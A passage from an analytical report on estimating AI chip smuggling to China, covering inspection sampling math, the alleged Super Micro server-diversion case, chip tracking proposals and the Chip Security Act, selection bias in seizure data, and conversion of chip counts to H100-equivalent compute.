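P(miss) = C(N − D, n) / C(N, n) ≈ (1 − D/N)ⁿ

where C(a, b) is again the number of ways to choose b items from a. The approximation works when the sample is a small part of the list. These are the smallest samples that give a 95% chance of finding at least one fake among 2,107 servers:

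| Share that is fake | Fake servers | Servers to test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 2,107 | 1 |
| 50% | 1,053 | 5 |
| 10% | 211 | 29 |
| 5% | 105 | 58 |
| 1% | 21 | 279 |
| One server | 1 | 2,002 |

When fakes are a small share of a long list, the inspector needs a sample of about three divided by that share. The length of the list matters much less. If 5 percent are fake, the inspector has to test 51 servers out of 200, or 59 out of 20,000.

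All of this assumes that the test always detects a fake. If it detected only half of them, the inspector would need about twice as many tests. Counting server cases may not detect any. If the warehouse were full of good replicas, an inspector could count all 2,107 and find nothing wrong, but switching on a single server would expose the fraud.

After 58 tests with no failures, the inspector can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 5% of the listed servers are fake. At that limit, about 105 servers, or 840 chips, could still be missing.

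Genuine servers can also fail to start. If 2% of them did, an inspector who tested 58 would have a 69% chance of finding at least one that failed, even in an inventory with no replicas. The inspector should therefore open any server that fails and check whether the right boards are inside. If six of the 58 turned out to be replicas, the best estimate would be about 220 replicas on the whole list, with a 95% interval from roughly 80 to 450.

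The sample has to cover every site. If the owner keeps equal numbers of servers at ten sites and all the fakes are at one of them, an inspector who visits two sites at random has a 20% chance of visiting the site with the fakes, however many servers they test at each. The inspector should also draw the sample after receiving the list and keep it secret until the test, because an owner who knew which 58 servers would be tested could pass with 58 genuine servers and 2,049 replicas.

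### The Super Micro case

On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment charging Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro who was then on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, the general manager of its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* gives the prosecutors' account and stresses that every fact in it is an allegation.

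Company-1, the Southeast Asian buyer, allegedly placed the $2.5 billion worth of orders in 2024 and 2025. Super Micro delivered the servers through its Taiwan facilities, and Company-1 then allegedly had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. False records named Company-1 as the final user.

As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Prosecutors also accuse Chang of arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases. Such leases could also mislead an analyst who compared a buyer's purchases with its documented power capacity.

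Scannell (2026) reported in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* that during the August 2025 audit, one auditor was allegedly off-site, enjoying entertainment at Company-1's expense, while Sun supplied photographs and videos of the staged servers. Even a genuine count of 2,107 would have been far below the about 10,000 servers that Epoch AI estimates Company-1's purchases would fill, although Company-1 may not have received all of them by August, and the audit may not have covered every warehouse.

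Prosecutors say that in December, just before the Commerce Department's own check, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker swapping stickers on some of the same replicas. Sun then allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm, EconoTimes reported.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists the four counts as conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November, a month after the first reports of the plea. The agreement requires Sun to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask. Sentencing is due in September 2027.

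The plea settles Sun's guilt on those counts. It doesn't prove the case against Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, or against Chang, who has not appeared in court. It also doesn't establish how many of the 2,107 servers were replicas. Super Micro is not a defendant, and Constantin reports that the company said its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

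Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*, reports that Nvidia responded to the charges by calling the enforcement mechanisms "rigorous and effective". That is hard to reconcile with the indictment. If prosecutors are right, Company-1 kept buying for months after the first real servers had gone, and used some of the same replicas for both a company audit and a government inspection.

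### Making an inspection harder to fool

Several safeguards could help, but each deals with a different problem:

| Safeguard | Problem it addresses | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspector chooses the sample | The owner shows only its genuine machines | Covers only machines on the list |
| Functional test | Replicas and empty cases | Needs power, cooling and time |
| Identity read from the chip | Moved labels, or one machine shown twice | The chip must be running |
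| Location check | Machines that leave after the inspection | The chip must be online |
| Registry of chips | Machines missing from the owner's list | Omits older chips and depends on honest scrap records |

In a functional test, the inspector runs a standard calculation on a server and compares its speed with what that server model should achieve. The test should cover all eight chips, because a server can start with some of them missing. If one chip were missing from each of the 2,107 servers, a quick test might still pass every server, although the missing chips would be enough to fill 263 servers.

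The main burden of testing is time. At half an hour per server, one team would need 29 hours to test 58 servers and about 140 hours to test 279. Boxed servers take longer because each one has to be unpacked and connected to power. A warehouse may not have enough power, so inspectors might need to bring a test bench or move the sample to a data centre.

Functional tests can't show whether inspectors have seen the same machine before. Suppose an owner declares 1,000 servers at each of two sites but has only 1,000 in total. If the owner moves them between visits, every server will pass the tests at both sites. But if the inspectors read the chips' identities from 58 random servers at each site, there is a 97% chance that at least one server will appear in both samples. The reasoning is the same as for overlapping lists, except that a single match is enough to expose the fraud.

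The private key inside the chip is the most reliable source of that identity. Nvidia described in May 2026 how its Fleet Intelligence software uses such keys. A program on the server collects measurements of the chip's configuration, and the device signs them using certificates that trace back to Nvidia. An Nvidia service then compares the measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or fail. The software can repeat this check daily.

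Fleet Intelligence offers this check only for Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It can monitor H100s and H200s but doesn't verify them in the same way. If Epoch AI is right that about half of Company-1's chips were Blackwell B200s, the check would not have been available for the rest.

The result also depends on who inspects. A supplier's own staff may know the equipment best, but the supplier loses a customer if its staff find a problem. Given prosecutors' claims about the "friendly" auditor, a second inspector should probably repeat part of any sample, preferably someone whom neither the seller nor the buyer chose.

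### Checking location remotely

An inspection shows where machines were on one day. To check whether they stay there, a supplier could ping each chip regularly and estimate its location from how long the reply takes.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip delay allows at most 100 kilometres of distance. If a computer in Singapore gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip that sent it is within 500 kilometres and can't be in China. A slow reply is inconclusive, because the owner can delay a reply but can't speed it up. A reply that takes 60 milliseconds could come from anywhere within 6,000 kilometres, a range that includes Malaysia and all of China.

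The calculation locates whichever machine replies, so the chip should sign the message with its own key. Otherwise the calculation may locate only the computer running the reporting software.

A chip that stops replying could be broken, in storage or in another country. Inspectors can't tell which from the lack of a reply, but they can use it to choose which servers to test. Suppose that 21 of the 2,107 servers are replicas, and that they are among 100 servers that don't report. For a 95% chance of finding a replica, an inspector would need to test 12 of the silent servers, or 279 servers if sampling from the whole list. If all the servers are in boxes, none of them report, so this method doesn't narrow the search.

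Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as an optional management tool for data-centre operators, and said its chips had no hardware tracking technology or kill switch. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require the software at neoclouds (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The software estimates location from communication delay and other technical data, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026).

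The software monitors more than 100,000 data-centre chips, which may be fewer than Megaspeed alone imported. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that this number measures how widely customers have adopted the tool, not whether it prevents diversion. Nvidia hasn't given a start date for the new requirement or explained exactly how it will verify locations during audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia also hasn't announced penalties for customers who don't comply.

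Those details matter because the customer controls the servers. A company that has sent its servers to China won't report their new location voluntarily. The requirement could still work if Nvidia compares the chips that report their location with the chips it sold, and refuses further sales to customers who can't explain the difference.

Some resellers worry about the burden on honest customers. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which has its Asia-Pacific hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the new US export rules could end up "vilifying an entire region". His customers had already passed background checks and now faced more compliance requirements. He was still willing to use Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval.

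### Following chips from factory to scrap

A registry would give inspectors a list that the owner didn't write. The manufacturer would enter each chip's identity when the chip left the factory, and later entries would record every sale, move, repair and disposal. Inspectors could then ask an owner to produce particular chips. If police found an undeclared server, they could look up the last registered owner of its chips.

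The idea of inspecting declared chips predates the current smuggling cases. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposed a system for checking whether anyone was training large AI models in breach of agreed rules. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in their memory, and inspectors would examine a sample of chips to see what their owners had been training. Because an owner could evade this by using chips that inspectors didn't know about, Shavit also wanted governments to monitor the chip supply chain. Current proposals mostly concern this monitoring, which tracks where chips are rather than what they are computing.

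A registry would make a material balance much easier, since receipts and transfers would come from the same records. Entries for scrapped chips would be the weakest. If 5 percent of a 100,000-chip fleet failed every year, the owner would report 5,000 chips as scrapped each year and could hide diverted chips among them. Inspectors would need to see the remains and read whatever markings survived, much as UNSCOM did with Iraqi missile engines.

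A US registry would also take years to cover most of the hardware. It would miss chips already smuggled to China unless manufacturers added their old sales records, and even those would show only the first buyer. It would not include Huawei's chips. For an estimate of China's total holdings, the registry would mainly limit how much new diversion an analyst had to allow for.

### The Chip Security Act

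Congress is close to making some form of monitoring compulsory. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to none in March 2026, shortly after the Super Micro indictment, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed on 3 December to include the act in the annual defence bill. This was the last approval it needed from congressional leaders. It is not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

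The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad, within a year of enactment under the committee's version. The department could choose location signals, but Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic on-site audits or inventories" would also qualify. ZDNet Korea reports that the bill doesn't force companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown, and that the department could waive some of the rules. The department would also have to write rules for reporting unauthorised moves and changes of user, and those reports could supply some of a registry's entries.

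Super Micro's audit in August 2025 was itself an on-site inventory, so the act could in principle allow a method that allegedly failed to detect thousands of replicas. That will depend largely on whether the department specifies random samples and functional tests.

Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, and that owners could remove incriminating items before inspectors arrived. The objection is sound, but the main danger here is that an owner whose servers have gone to China will bring in substitutes. Short notice and unpredictable dates would make that harder, because the owner needs time to do it.

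The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says that Nvidia's own staff reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. Nvidia didn't respond to a request to confirm this.

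Nvidia's decision to require some customers to run location software has since weakened the claim that tracking is infeasible. It is still fair to call tracking untested, because Nvidia has shown that its software can monitor chips whose owners cooperate but hasn't published a trial against an owner trying to hide a transfer. A useful trial would have one team move a few servers without warning and measure how long another team took to notice.

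Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in the new year. It would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. A chip in China without a valid licence would still count towards China's holdings, but it would add nothing to China's usable computing power if the check worked.

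## Why seized and discovered samples are unrepresentative

Investigators can't sample smuggled servers at random because nobody has a complete list of them. They see only the servers that a customs officer happened to find, a broker talked about or a court case exposed. Some servers are much more likely than others to be discovered in these ways. The resulting error, called selection bias, doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

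Suppose a factory has made 1,000 tanks, numbered from 1, but the newest 200 are still with training units, where the enemy can't capture them. An analyst who reads 20 numbers at the front will typically calculate a 95% upper bound of about 890. With 50 numbers, the bound will typically be about 830, even further below the true total. Simon acknowledges that he calculated his probabilities by assuming the enemy was equally likely to capture every tank, and that they don't include any doubt about that assumption.

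The main biases don't all push an estimate in the same direction:

| Bias | Usual effect on the estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Officials search where they searched before | Known routes look too important |
| Large schemes attract attention | Total too high, if the analyst uses the detection rate of an average scheme |
| Careless smugglers get caught | Total too low, because smugglers look easier to catch than they are |
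| Old equipment reaches investigators late | Recent total too low |
| Collectors record what interests them | Neglected types too low |
| Several people report one shipment | Total too high |
| Allegations include goods that never arrived | Total too high |
| Sellers and informants exaggerate | Total too high |

### Where officials look

US border officers seized an average of 115 guns a year at the Mexican border between 2014 and 2019. They then inspected more outbound traffic at some crossings and seized 321 guns in ten months, according to *Firearms Trafficking* (2021), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The extra inspections are a much more likely explanation for the increase than a rise in smuggling. The Mexican government estimates that smugglers bring in 200,000 guns a year from the United States, which means officers had been seizing about one in 1,700. An analyst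 who assumed they were still seizing that share would have concluded that smuggling had risen to about 670,000 guns a year.

Drug seizures have the same problem. UNODC, the United Nations drugs and crime office, warns that seizures depend on how much traffickers move, how hard officials try to intercept it and how well traffickers avoid them. Reports of seizures in Afghanistan fell sharply after the Taliban took power in August 2021, and UNODC says this makes it hard to assess trafficking there. The fall mainly reflects how much the authorities reported, rather than a collapse in the drug trade.

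Police choose which guns to trace as well as where to search. A trace follows a gun from its maker to its first retail buyer. The US firearms bureau, ATF, carries out these traces and warns that traced guns "do not constitute a random sample". Police can request a trace for any investigative reason, and they don't trace every gun used in crime.

ATF found that 70 percent of the guns recovered in Mexico and submitted for tracing between 2014 and 2018 came from the United States. But only the federal Attorney General's office submitted guns, so the figure leaves out thousands that Mexican states had recovered. The share among all recovered guns could be higher or lower. GAO later noted that six state agencies had gained access to the tracing system by August 2021, so if the American share changes after that, the cause may be the additional agencies submitting guns.

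Guns that officials stop at the border can also differ from those that get through. GAO found that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement had studied smuggling trends using 1,012 guns seized in the United States, but hadn't analysed the data on 56,000 American guns recovered in Mexico. The smaller sample contains only failed shipments, so it may mostly reflect methods that don't work. An analyst who studied smuggling routes using only the AI servers seized at Kuala Lumpur airport would also be leaving out the shipments that got through.

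The airport seizures also gave Malaysian officers a reason to check similar cargo more often. The US licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries will probably lead to more cases there because investigators will have more records. An increase in cases wouldn't prove that these countries' share of the smuggling had grown. Smugglers might even have moved to Vietnam or India, which the new rule doesn't cover.

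### Which smugglers come to light, and when

Large orders attract attention. Epoch AI describes a broker, known as William, who arranged a $120 million server order for a Chinese appliance company. The order was so large that Nvidia had to send staff to inspect the installation. A buyer who split the purchase into 50 small orders might have avoided the inspection.

Seized samples also tend to overrepresent careless smugglers. If the only known smugglers are those who left false papers or appeared on surveillance video, investigators can easily overestimate their chances of catching the rest. Careless smugglers also tend to appear on several lists, which makes population estimates based on the overlap between lists too low.

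Even a large scheme can take years to become public. The Indian Express reported that the Super Micro scheme allegedly began around October 2023, and prosecutors announced charges 29 months later. Epoch AI notes that a long gap also separated the US government's hold on shipments to the buyer from the indictment. A scheme that began in July 2024 and took as long to surface would be coming to light only now. The known cases will therefore overrepresent older chips.

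Wartime analysts had much less trouble with delays because new equipment soon reached the front. According to Ruggles and Brodie, by January 1945 they knew from gearbox numbers how many Panthers Germany had built in November. An AI server, however, can spend its whole working life in a Chinese data centre without an outsider seeing its serial number.

Stocks can also hide a recent change. The Taliban banned opium poppy in April 2022, and the 2023 harvest was 95 percent smaller than the previous year's. Officials in the region were still seizing heroin at the end of 2023, though at a lower rate. UNODC notes that traffickers can hold and release stocks, so a cut in production may take time to affect the trade. For the same reason, a raid on a chip broker might take months to reduce sales.

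### What collectors record

The wartime analysts' worst estimates were for assault guns, which Germany mounted on tank chassis and Allied field teams neglected. The estimates were 18 percent too low for 1940 and 1941, 71 percent too low for 1942, and 62 percent too low for 1943. In 1942 Germany built about three and a half times as many assault guns as the analysts estimated, and in 1943 it built more than two and a half times as many.

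A better formula couldn't have fixed this. The average-gap method can account for a few unseen vehicles in a series, but only if someone has at least one serial number from that series.

Rules about what to record can have a similar effect. Some of UNODC's charts leave out seizures of less than a kilogram. Heroin shipments became smaller in several regions after the Taliban's ban, so these charts may understate how much the typical shipment shrank.

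Chip investigators could have a blind spot of this kind. All the models named in Epoch AI's list of known smuggling cases are Nvidia's. That may be because smugglers' customers prefer Nvidia chips, but reporters and prosecutors may also be less likely to look for restricted chips from other makers. Scaling up the Nvidia cases wouldn't show how many AMD chips had been smuggled.

### Repeated reports and exaggeration

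Analysts can count the same shipment twice when their sources overlap. Gate of the Era's sales of almost $400 million are part of the $1 billion that the Financial Times reported for the 2025 ban on the H20, so adding the two figures would overstate the trade by almost 40 percent. The possible overlap with the Super Micro indictment is harder to remove, because the newspaper repeatedly mentioned Super Micro servers but also mentioned Dell and Asus servers, and it didn't give each maker's share.

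An alleged smuggling conspiracy can involve more hardware than prosecutors say was diverted, because a conspiracy charge covers plans as well as deliveries. Associated Press' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) begins with a conspiracy to smuggle "billions of dollars" worth of servers to China, and only later gives the value of the servers allegedly diverted, which was at least $510 million.

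Brokers have a commercial reason to exaggerate, since customers may prefer one who seems to have handled thousands of chips. Epoch AI's list includes 2,400 chips from William and 4,800 from another broker, known as Mike. Their deals make up about a quarter of the computing power outside the two largest cases. If the chip counts come mainly from the brokers themselves, an analyst should look for contracts or photographs before giving them as much weight as a plea agreement.

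Informants can mislead even when some of them are right. Allied analysts had so many contradictory reports from prisoners and secret sources that they could find one to support any output figure for any German factory. Ruggles and Brodie recall that analysts chose the figures that seemed reasonable to them, and that German propaganda had influenced that judgment. This helps explain why the conventional tank estimates were so far above the true figures.

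### Checking whether a sample is even

To test whether serial numbers are spread evenly, as they should be in a random sample, we can divide the series into equal parts and count the finds in each. Suppose 40 serial numbers fall into four equal parts as 16, 12, 8 and 4, when we would expect about 10 in each. The standard chi-squared test squares each difference, divides it by the expected number and adds up the results:

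(6² + 2² + 2² + 6²)/10 = 8

Fewer than 5 percent of random samples would give 8 or more. Either the investigators were more likely to find older items, or the maker skipped some of the later numbers.

The tank makers left some blocks of 100 serial numbers part-filled, so a representative sample could contain fewer high numbers than low ones, but not significantly more. None of the four tank types failed this test, and the analysts took that as evidence that the sample was fairly representative.

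An even spread doesn't prove that a sample is complete, however. In the example of the 1,000 tanks, the captured numbers would be spread evenly between 1 and 800, so the sample would pass the test. Comparing the real sample with simulated ones, as Simon suggests, wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the simulation would also be based on the captured tanks.

### Splitting and weighting the sample

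The tyre analysts found a serious bias in their sample and corrected it. Almost 60 percent of their 2,000 or so tyres came from aircraft, but their serial-number estimates showed that aircraft tyres were only 15 percent of German output. German records for 1943 later put the share at 14 percent. The British had collected many of the tyres from aircraft shot down over Britain, which made an aircraft tyre about 8.5 times as likely as a truck tyre to enter the sample:

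(60/15) / (40/85) = 8.5

This mattered because the analysts estimated the output of four smaller firms solely from their share of the sample. Two firms might each make 1,000 tyres a month, with one making only truck tyres and the other making half its tyres for aircraft. The second firm would look almost five times as large in the mixed sample.

The analysts solved this problem by stratifying the sample, which means dividing it into groups and analysing each separately. Once they had separated aircraft tyres from truck tyres, each major maker's share of the sample matched its share of output as estimated from serial numbers. The match was a useful check because the serial-number estimate depends mostly on how high a firm's numbers run, while its share of the sample depends on how many of its tyres the collectors found.

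The analysts reasonably concluded that the place of capture made little difference to the truck tyre sample. Many of the tyres came from North Africa, and Germany might have sent different makers' tyres to different fronts. But the sample included tyres from every known German tyre plant, and the plants didn't specialise except in aircraft tyres. Many units had also moved from Russia to Africa and taken their vehicles with them.

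Stratifying the sample doesn't help if one group has no finds, as with the neglected assault guns, and it works badly if the groups are too small. Chip analysts could separate cases by size, route and chip generation, but with only 12 known cases, most groups would be empty.

If analysts know each item's chance of discovery, they can weight the finds instead. An item with a one-in-ten chance counts as ten items: itself and nine others that nobody found. The estimated total is

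N̂ = Σ 1/pᵢ

where pᵢ is the chance of finding item i. Suppose police recover 100 rifles and 900 pistols, then trace half of the rifles and a tenth of the pistols. Rifles would be 36 percent of the traces but only 10 percent of the recovered guns. Weighting each traced rifle by two and each pistol by ten gives the correct numbers again.

Those weights correct only for the choice of which guns to trace. Tracing every recovered gun removes that source of bias, but it doesn't affect which guns police recover. ATF says that traces can be representative of the guns offenders use in places where police trace every gun they recover. *Ghost guns and crime* compares recovered guns in Los Angeles and San Diego, where police record every crime gun they recover. It warns that these are still only a small fraction of the guns involved in crime, and that the fraction depends on how actively police search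 for them.

Weights can also correct for delays in discovery. If half of all smuggling schemes are discovered within two years, an analyst can double the quantities in known cases from two years ago. But analysts can measure the delay only for schemes that have already been discovered. This leaves out the slowest ones, so the estimated delays will be too short and the correction too small.

### Comparing independent components

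If a product has several numbered parts, an analyst can estimate the same total from each of them. For example, the wartime analysts checked their tank estimates against engine numbers. If two parts give very different totals, at least one sample must be unrepresentative or one assumed numbering rule must be wrong.

The assault-gun error could have been much smaller if the analysts had acted on the disagreement between their vehicle and gun estimates. For three types of 7.5-centimetre gun, the errors were +4, −2 and −20 percent. The analysts should have given the gun numbers more weight than the vehicle sample, which was missing whole types.

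Finding out which sample is defective is better than averaging the two estimates. If the guns had indicated 100 vehicles and the vehicle markings only 29, the average would have been 65, still about a third too low. Agreement between parts is weaker evidence than disagreement, because parts can share an error, as the V-1's components did.

### Leaving out the largest cases

Another simple test is to remove the largest case and recalculate the total. If the answer changes greatly, it depends on whatever made that case visible. Epoch AI's list is a good candidate, since Super Micro and Megaspeed supply about 252,000 of its 282,000 H100e. The estimates below use the middle of each case's range, the 80 percent accuracy factor and a 25 percent detection rate:

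| Cases included | Alleged H100e | Estimated total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 12 | 282,000 | 610,000 |
| Without Megaspeed | 171,000 | 430,000 |
| Without Super Micro | 141,000 | 270,000 |
| Without either | 30,000 | 96,000 |

Removing both cuts the estimate by 84 percent. By contrast, removing Aperia, the third-largest case, lowers it by only about 5 percent.

The 96,000 figure isn't a better estimate, because there is good evidence that at least some of the Super Micro servers reached China. But the test shows that the 610,000 estimate assumes the same 25 percent detection rate for every case. At that rate, there are three undetected chips for every detected one, which implies undetected smuggling equal to about six more schemes the size of Super Micro and Megaspeed.

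That seems like a lot, given how few suppliers can fill such orders. We can allow for this by giving the two large cases a higher detection rate than the ten smaller ones. After the discounts, the large cases contribute 129,000 H100e and the smaller ones 24,000:

| Detection rate for large schemes | Detection rate for smaller schemes | Estimated total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 25% | 610,000 |
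| 50% | 25% | 350,000 |
| 100% | 25% | 225,000 |
| 100% | 5% | 610,000 |

If the public already knows about every large scheme, the total is 225,000 H100e, below Epoch AI's overall 90% interval. To get back to 610,000, we would have to assume that only 5% of smaller-scale smuggling becomes public.

A detection rate of 100 percent is probably too high, though. The allegation that Alice Huang's network moved 240,000 chips became public after Epoch AI compiled its list. Some of those chips may have passed through Megaspeed, but if the allegation is even half true, the list missed a lot of large-scale smuggling. About 50 percent seems more plausible for large schemes, but this is a guess.

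The ten smaller cases average about 3,000 H100e each, so finding another dozen like them would add about 36,000 to the known total. Investigators would probably learn more by tracing the servers from the largest orders in Southeast Asia.

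## From a count of chips to usable compute and models

Even an accurate count of an actor's chips wouldn't show what the actor can do with them. A thousand of Nvidia's newest chips have more than ten times the computing power of a thousand H20s. Chips also can't train a large model without both enough electricity and a fast network.

### Adding up a mixed haul

Suppose investigators find five kinds of chip in one warehouse and convert them to H100 equivalents (H100e). An H100's peak 8-bit speed is 1,979 trillion operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). An A100's is 624 trillion, so it counts as 0.315 H100e.

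| Chip | Number found | H100e each | Total H100e | Memory bandwidth, in H100s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 800 | 0.315 | 252 | 480 |
| H100 | 400 | 1 | 400 | 400 |
| H20 | 400 | 0.15 | 60 | 480 |
| B200 | 160 | 2.5 | 400 | 380 |
| Huawei 910C | 200 | 0.77 | 154 | 190 |
| Total | 1,960 | | about 1,270 | about 1,930 |

The last column compares how fast the chips can read their own memory. The H20s supply 5 percent of the haul's operations but a quarter of its memory bandwidth.

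Memory bandwidth often limits how fast chips can run a language model. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each one the chips must read the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, from memory. Bandwidth limits training less because the chips do far more arithmetic for each read. ChinaTalk estimates that China legally bought about 1.5 million H20s. These equal about 224,000 H100s by operations but about 1.8 million by bandwidth, and ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 for running models.

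H100e leaves out the amount of memory too. An H200 has 141 gigabytes and an H100 has 80, but they count the same.

For Chinese chips, even the number of operations per second is uncertain. Epoch AI found no published 8-bit figure for Huawei's 910C, so it doubled the 16-bit one. For Cambricon's Siyuan 590, it used a reported 8-bit figure, which gives 0.26 H100e. Doubling a reported 16-bit figure instead would give 0.35, about a third more.

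Newer chips can also outperform older ones by far more than the difference in their H100e ratings. Nvidia claims that its GB200 racks run the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 30 times the performance per watt of H200s. Based on Epoch AI's figures for operations and server power, the advantage should be about 1.8 times. Nvidia chose a favourable case, in which each user gets very fast replies, so 30 is probably near the top of the range. But to estimate how many users the equipment could serve, an analyst still needs tests of real models as well as H100e.

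### Networks, software and power

Jensen Huang has argued that China can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. "AI is a parallel computing problem, isn't it?" he said on a podcast, according to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*. He is partly right. Huawei follows this strategy by linking 384 chips in its CloudMatrix system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's rack.

Chips training one model must constantly exchange results, so they need fast connections. In Nvidia's rack, each chip can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others, but only about 100 to chips in other racks, according to Epoch AI. Each chip in Huawei's system can send 400 gigabytes a second. A smuggler's customers may have much worse connections, because they buy servers a few at a time and may not get the matching network equipment. If 200 companies each hold 50 smuggled H100s, the country has 10,000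 H100e, but none of the companies could train a leading model on its own.

Nvidia designed the H800 for China with the H100's arithmetic speed but slower links. Each chip counts as one H100e, so a total in H100e doesn't show the difference in link speed.

Software can make an even larger difference. According to Epoch AI, the program used to run a model can change performance more than tenfold on identical hardware. Nvidia's programming tools are much more mature than Huawei's. When DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei chips, it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. An estimator who counts those Huawei chips at full value for training would overestimate the actor's capacity, though the chips may still be useful for running finished models.

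Limited electricity constrains older chips most because they do less computing per watt. By Epoch AI's figures for server power, one megawatt can run about 1,230 A100s, 780 H100s or 550 GB200s, not counting power for cooling. These provide roughly 390, 780 and 1,400 H100 equivalents (H100e) respectively. An owner who is short of power might therefore leave working A100s switched off.

### Failures, repairs and spare parts

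Chips also wear out. Epoch AI puts their typical lifespan at three to six years, but ChinaTalk doesn't subtract burnt-out chips from its total for China. For now, the resulting error is fairly small. The A100s and A800s that China bought legally before October 2023 are the oldest large group and amount to only about 100,000 H100e. Even if all of them had failed, China's total would fall by less than 4 percent.

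Smuggled chips are harder to keep running because Nvidia won't service them. Their owners may have to set some servers aside for parts, and those servers would count as holdings but supply no computing power.

The evidence that Chinese firms repair restricted chips is thin. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan raids 12 locations in its first formal crackdown* refers to reports of thriving repair shops for illicit Nvidia processors, and of firms that strip restricted chips from dead boards and build new cards around them. It gives no figure for how many chips these firms handle.

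Reusing chips from failed boards on any scale would complicate a count. An analyst who wrote off a failed board would miss a chip that someone had moved to another board. Counting both boards would include that chip twice. Counting by the identifier inside each chip would avoid both errors, because the identifier moves with the chip.

### China's total

ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100e, published in spring 2026, is still the most complete public breakdown of China's computing power:

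| Source of compute | Median, H100e | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Without the rented chips, the total inside China is about 1.8 million. Smuggled chips make up a quarter of it, or a third with Epoch AI's higher estimate of smuggling.

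China's total was well above the capacity of any single American AI developer, but not many times larger. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025.

The match with ChinaTalk's demand-based estimate, also 2.8 million, is less impressive than it looks. ChinaTalk first estimated that running AI models and related software in China keeps 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. It divided this by 55 percent to account for deployed chips often being idle, then added 128,000 for training, to get 558,000. It then divided by 20 percent, which it defines as the share of all chips China has ever bought that are working at a given moment.

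The last step seems to allow for idle time twice, since the 558,000 already includes idle chips. The chips working at a given moment would be the 237,000 plus about 34,000 for training, averaged over the year. Dividing their sum by 20 percent gives only about 1.4 million. The 20 percent is also a guess, and ChinaTalk's range of 10 to 30 percent would put its published total anywhere from 5.6 million (at 10 percent) to 1.9 million (at 30 percent).

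An official Chinese figure could provide another check. A commenter on ChinaTalk's article cited a government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That is about 1.6 million H100e if the speaker meant 16-bit operations, which is close to ChinaTalk's total for compute inside China, but only about 800,000 if the speaker meant 8-bit operations.

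These totals mostly describe the end of 2025, and China has added a lot of hardware since. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100e. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that Alibaba and Baidu are expected to make about 1 million chips and Cambricon 300,000. At the conversion rates for those firms' earlier chips, this output would add about 230,000 H100e. The total inside China would then be roughly 2.9 million H100e by the end of 2026, before adding this year's smuggled chips or subtracting failures. Chinese companies have also bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards this year, which are useful mainly for simpler work.

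### Foreign parts in Huawei's chips

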